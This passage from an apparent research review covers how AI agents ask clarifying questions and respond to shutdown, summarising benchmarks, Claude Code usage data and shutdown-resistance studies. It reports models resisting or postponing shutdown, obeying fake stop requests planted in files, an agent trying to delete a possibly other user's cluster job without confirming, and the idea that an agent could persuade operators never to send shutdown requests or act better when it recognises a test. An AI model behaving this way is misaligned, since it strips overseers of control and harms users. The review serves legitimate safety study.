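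In a second test, the agent planned cooking tasks in a simulated household for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it hadn't seen before. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because the method can't yet handle questions during a task.

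REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions whose answers are useful only together. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it in live conversations with real users.

### Questions that reduce uncertainty

A common alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, whether or not the answer would change what the agent does. The agent measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities,

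$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and the information gain is the expected fall in $H$ after the answer.

In the Santa example, asking which film she means gains 0.88 bits. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether she wants the answer for a quiz or for homework, considers both equally likely, and would give the same answer in either case. Asking which it is gains a full bit, so an agent that maximises information gain asks that first, even though the reply can't improve its answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their method, REVOIR, becomes equivalent to maximising information gain if the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true intent. In their tests, the information-gain version with the highest word limits asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.54, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.55.

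Information gain does have a practical advantage, since a designer can use it to train an agent without rating every answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on behalf of another agent that handles customer service requests. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order database, the small model decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

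$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, q, a) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big],$$

where $G$ is a description of the customer's true goal in $L$ tokens (pieces of text), $x$ the conversation so far, $q$ the question and $a$ the reply. A question earns a reward if the reply makes the true goal more probable to the model, and not asking earns 0. In training, the simulated customer gave details only in response to specific and relevant questions. Otherwise the model could have earned the reward with vague ones.

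Deng and colleagues trained the model on retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five customer service agents, success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when the model asked an average of 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. In a separate test, success peaked at a moderate number of questions and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to the extra text distracting the agent. Even on the airline tasks, where the improvement was largest, average success rose only from 24.5% to 29.9%, a gain of fewer than three tasks out of 50.

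### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent can also report how uncertain it is and ask whenever its uncertainty is high. But an agent shopping for a shirt may be uncertain because hundreds of shirts fit the description or because the person forgot to mention the size, and asking helps much more when the size is missing.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instructs the agent to report two numbers at every step. The first is how incomplete the request is, from 0 for fully specified to 1 for missing critical details. The second is how confident the agent is in its next action. If the first number is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

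Matsnev tested this with five language models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. An agent's F1 score was high only if it asked about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. The average score was 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, about 0.28 higher than for agents that reported only a single confidence score.

The averages include some poor results. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests. Reporting the extra number also seems to make agents slightly worse at completing tasks. Across all the benchmarks, agents completed 28.6% of tasks when they reported a single confidence score and 27.0% when they reported both numbers. Matsnev found that in some failures the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

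The threshold of 0.5 also does not change with the stakes. A missing shirt colour and a missing account number for a payment could get the same score, even though a wrong guess about the payment would do far more harm.

### A stated price per question

People differ in how much they mind being asked, and the same person may prefer a short question while driving and a long answer at a desk. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an agent that takes such preferences as numbers. It can give one answer, list answers to several interpretations, or ask a question first. Its reward is

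$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer},$$

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent receives α, the price of a question, and β, the price of a word, along with the person's request.

If we ignore the words that every answer needs, guessing "Gwenn" in the Santa question is worth 70. If naming both actors takes ten extra words, it is worth 100 − 10β, and asking is worth 100 − α. When α is 20 and β is 0.7, naming both is the best choice, at 93. If β rises to 5, naming both is worth only 50 and the agent should ask, for 80. If α then rises to 40, asking is worth only 60 and the agent should guess.

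To train the agent, Berant and colleagues generated many conversations between two copies of a language model, one playing the person. For each request and pair of penalties, they found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all the possible intents, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count as a good strategy. They then trained the agent on the best conversations that followed this sequence, and repeated the process three times. The agent could ask at most one question per conversation.

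On a set of general knowledge questions, the trained agent asked less often as the price rose. Two stronger Gemini models, which received the prices only as instructions, responded less well:

| Price per question | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty for asking rose. Both Gemini models were more accurate than the trained agent on ambiguous questions but earned a lower reward, −15 and −20 compared with 6.6. Always answering directly earned 1.3. An agent trained only on direct answers, which almost always answered directly, earned 3.6, and choosing the best sequence of moves with hindsight would have earned 15.8. The trained agent also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. On ambiguous questions about financial documents,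 it earned 54, while an agent that always asked earned 45.

### Success rates leave out harm

None of these experiments tests whether asking prevents harmful actions. In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of the house was finished and how much work the person had to do. The tests of REVOIR measured the quality of answers and the share of preferences satisfied. Berant and colleagues measured accuracy and the penalties incurred in achieving it, and Deng and colleagues measured the share of tasks completed. Matsnev comes closer by testing whether agents notice that a request is incomplete, but the score doesn't depend on the consequences of a wrong guess. The block-building calculations of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test whether a person can redirect an agent, but the worst that can happen is that the agent builds the wrong shape.

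Scoring agents by success rate affects what they learn about asking, because this measure counts a task as failed whether the agent did nothing or did something irreversible. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an action can be worse than doing nothing, so a human's "no" is valuable.

Suppose an agent is 99% sure which of two files the person wants to delete, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1. If deleting the right file is worth 1 and deleting the wrong one is worth 0, asking improves the expected result by only 0.01 before the penalty, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If deleting the wrong file is really worth −50, asking improves the expected result by 0.51, so the agent should ask.

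## Whether current AI agents ask and stop

Developers train models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to predict text and then to produce responses that score well with people, other models or automatic checks. They don't build them to play an assistance game. A model trained this way may still ask when it is unsure and stop when someone tells it to, but only experiments and records of real use can show how often.

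### Requests with a missing detail

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 500 requests for advice that each left out something crucial. A user might ask where to eat dinner, for example, without naming the city. OpenAI's o3 model marked every reply out of 10, deducting points for each fault. A reply lost 4 points if its questions missed the most important unknown, so the scores reflect the quality of the questions and are not the percentage of requests on which a model asked.

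In another 500 requests, the user wanted the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. Here a model scored well by leaving the decision to the user. Some of the average scores, as percentages, were as follows:

| Model | Asking about missing details | Leaving decisions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 81.4 | 44.0 |
| Grok 4 | 78.3 | 14.2 |
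| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 80.5 |
| o3 | 4.3 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.1 | 74.2 |

The average score for asking was 24.2% across all 25 models, and twelve of the older ones scored below 10%. The newest models, from the summer of 2025, did much better. Differences in training seem more likely to be the main reason than greater capability. o3 is a strong reasoning model but hardly asked anything, and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart scored 1.1% and 66.9%.

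The two columns also show little relation to each other. An agent that asked because it was unsure what the user valued would usually have reason to leave big decisions to the user as well. Grok 4 asked but rarely left big decisions to the user, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

A line of instructions can change the results. Sturgeon and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 one of two general instructions, either to support the user's autonomy or to follow requests directly and avoid follow-up questions. Scores for asking were 5 to 22 points higher with the first instruction than with the second, and 13 points higher on average.

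Every request in the test lacked something important, so a model that asked about everything would have done well. The test doesn't measure needless questions, and it covers only a single reply, with no action that could go wrong.

### Which piece do you mean?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a wrong guess has an immediate result. A person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells a model which pieces to place. The model can't see the target, but it sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the model should ask which one.

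The models seldom asked for clarification. Given pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Given written descriptions instead, they asked on 1.6%, 23.8% and 8.8%. Among the moves that each model made in both formats, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece from the pictures only 53% of the time, GPT-5 58% and GPT-5.5 67%.

The researchers also had each model state how likely every piece was to be the intended one. As they made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose from roughly that of an even choice among 4 pieces to that of an even choice among 16. But when they added pieces that resembled the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models often moved most of the probability to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar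 ones, and a model that does this has little reason to ask, judging by its stated probabilities.

The models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide to their mistakes. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong move and one right move, it was higher for the wrong move 55% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. A rule that flagged a move as doubtful whenever the model's uncertainty was above its median would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but it would also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones.

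GPT-5's questions were somewhat targeted. With pictures, it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original recording had placed the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of the turns where that model had placed the right one. The other two models asked too rarely for a reliable comparison.

### Pauses and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

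When Claude stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval before acting in 11%. So about six in ten pauses concerned what the user wanted. Most of the others were to gather test results or to request a missing password or other access, which concern facts about the world rather than preferences.

These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may cause some of the pauses. The company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so Claude may pause without calculating how much an answer would help.

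Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

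In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, a user asked the agent to update a README file, which explains a project to its readers, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Interrupting depends on someone noticing in time, whereas an agent that asks first gives the user a chance to correct it before it acts.

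Agents sometimes fail to ask when they should. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told the agent to cancel "my job", a program running on a shared cluster. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it without asking the user for a one-word confirmation.

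### What a habitual yes is worth

Claude Code has traditionally asked for permission by default before running commands or modifying files. In an early count, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026, and that a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off. Users look more carefully at some other questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

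If 97% of the commands are fine, a careful person will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. How much an agent learns from an approval depends on how much more often people approve good actions than bad ones, so it learns nothing if they approve everything.

To find out how often people approve bad actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own projects may be more careful.

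Suppose users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. These figures come from different groups, so the result is only rough. An agent that gives a command a 1% chance of being dangerous should lower that to 0.89% if the user approves. A refusal is more informative and should raise it to 4.4%.

These users also give the agent much less reason to ask. In an earlier example, an action was worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Δ, the incentive to ask, was 5 if the person was always right. With the users just described, refusals prevent an expected 0.01 × 0.136 × 500 = 0.68 units of harm but also block 0.99 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 units of good, so Δ is about 0.38. An agent that asks about everything can make people pay less attention to its questions. If these users refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, as the testers did after many requests, the harm prevented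 drops to 0.25 and Δ is slightly negative, so the agent would do better not to ask, even if asking took no time.

The puzzle experiment shows that what the agent tells people matters too. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded moves, of which 36.4% were correct, and asked what they would do in the place of the person giving the instructions. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to their answers:

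| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Chance that an accepted move is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79% | 78% | 37% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 54% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 41% |
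| The usual message and the model's board | 65% | 30% | 55% |

When participants saw only the usual message, which often just repeated the instruction, their approval was almost no evidence that a move was correct. A precise description helped a good deal. Expressions of doubt helped most when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong moves. When the model's own uncertainty determined which moves carried these expressions, participants rejected many correct moves and judged little better than chance.

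Anthropic presented its tester study as a reason to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which it began making the default in August 2026. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the check, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the check defeats malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads (Willison, 2026). The check's approval is another program's judgement, so it gives the agent no new information from the user about what the user wants.

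### Stopping in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models accept shutdown in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

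At first the models were given only a task to finish and a warning that shutdown was coming. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered its resistance to 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

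Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, clarified the instructions further for three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained how to carry out the shutdown, and also when they told the models that its purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist in the second case, so the result counts against self-preservation as the explanation. The researchers conclude that the original instructions left it unclear whether finishing the task or shutting down took priority. They don't claim that their wording would work in other settings, or that more trials would show no resistance.

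### Shutdown requests during recorded work

*ShutdownMod* inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents fixing software, working at a command line and helping real developers, with the developer sessions taken from *SWE-chat*. The tested model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that proved the request came from a trusted operator. The study tested seven models on six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

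The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software-fixing tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the tests based on developer sessions. Postponing counted as a failure. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the command-line tests.

An agent should not obey every message that tells it to stop, because anyone could have written it. In a separate set of tests, the researchers removed the signature and all mention of a trusted operator. They also planted 32 fake requests per model in files and other data that the agent read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The command-line results were as follows:

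| Model | Ignored a request it could verify | Ignored a request it couldn't verify | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

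Without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones, so an agent that resists less is not always safer. The signature let Fable 5 almost entirely avoid both resisting genuine requests and obeying fake ones. It obeyed every verified request at the command line and had ignored nearly all the fakes.

The tests cover only what happens after a request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing assigned tasks, and a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently.

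### Why some models carry on

Pressure to finish the task explains part of the resistance. In the tests based on developer sessions, agents put the task first in 25.8% of the non-compliant responses. In all three sets of recordings, agents resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled, presumably because they no longer had anything to gain by finishing. In the software-fixing tests, non-compliance also rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, when there was less left to do.

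In one case, Kimi verified a shutdown request but then postponed the shutdown because it had finished its fix and not yet submitted it. The operator may not have known this, so Kimi may have had private information, like the agent in the file-deletion game. Kimi could have solved the problem by telling the operator and then stopping, which would have left the decision with the operator.

Other failures look more like misunderstandings. Some models treated a warning that the budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry, although it included an order to stop. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the tests based on developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. At the command line, the most common reason models gave was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), but few of those models used the signature check that could have shown whether it was genuine.

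Doubts about who sent the request can't fully explain the non-compliance, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model received confirmation that the signature was genuine. The reasons models give may also not be the real causes. Another model sorted these reasons into categories, and about half the non-compliant responses in the software-fixing tests gave no reason.

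Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models acted as judges and rated how likely each conversation was to be a test. With the shutdown request included, the average rating was about 0.95 for the software-fixing recordings, 0.98 for the command-line recordings and 0.79 for the developer sessions. Conversations from real use scored 0.81, so the judges found the developer sessions about as convincing as real ones. If recognising a test greatly reduced resistance, one might expect more resistance in the developer sessions. Their resistance rate of 1.4% falls between the other two, but the tasks and scoring rules also differed, and the judges' ratings don't show what the tested models recognised.

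### From behaviour to beliefs

None of these tests directly measures what a model believes about a person's utility function. The puzzle comes closest, because the models gave probabilities for the pieces the person might mean. But calculating Δ also requires knowing how much worse a wrong piece is than no piece.

It is also unclear which probabilities to use. When GPT-4.1 named the piece it was placing, its output probability for that piece averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, the average was 55%, and it was right 53% of the time. If its behaviour depends on the first figure, it rarely asks because it is overconfident, but if it depends on the second, it places the piece despite estimating a large chance of being wrong.

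A model that stops when told to is just as hard to interpret. The order may have changed its estimate of what the person wants, as in the off-switch game. Or training may have taught it to follow such orders regardless of what it expects, which is closer to Nayebi's design. Clearer instructions should reduce resistance in both cases.

Researchers could test whether an agent is acting on value uncertainty or simply obeying by keeping the request the same and changing the stakes and the person's reliability. An agent that acts on value uncertainty should ask more when a wrong guess would do more harm, and give less weight to an order from someone who often makes mistakes. An agent that simply obeys should do neither. The tests with and without signatures are a partial version of this experiment, since they change how far the agent can trust the source. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the unsigned requests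 at the command line and none of the signed ones, as an agent that treats orders as evidence of what people want might do. But a model trained simply to distrust unsigned instructions would behave in much the same way.
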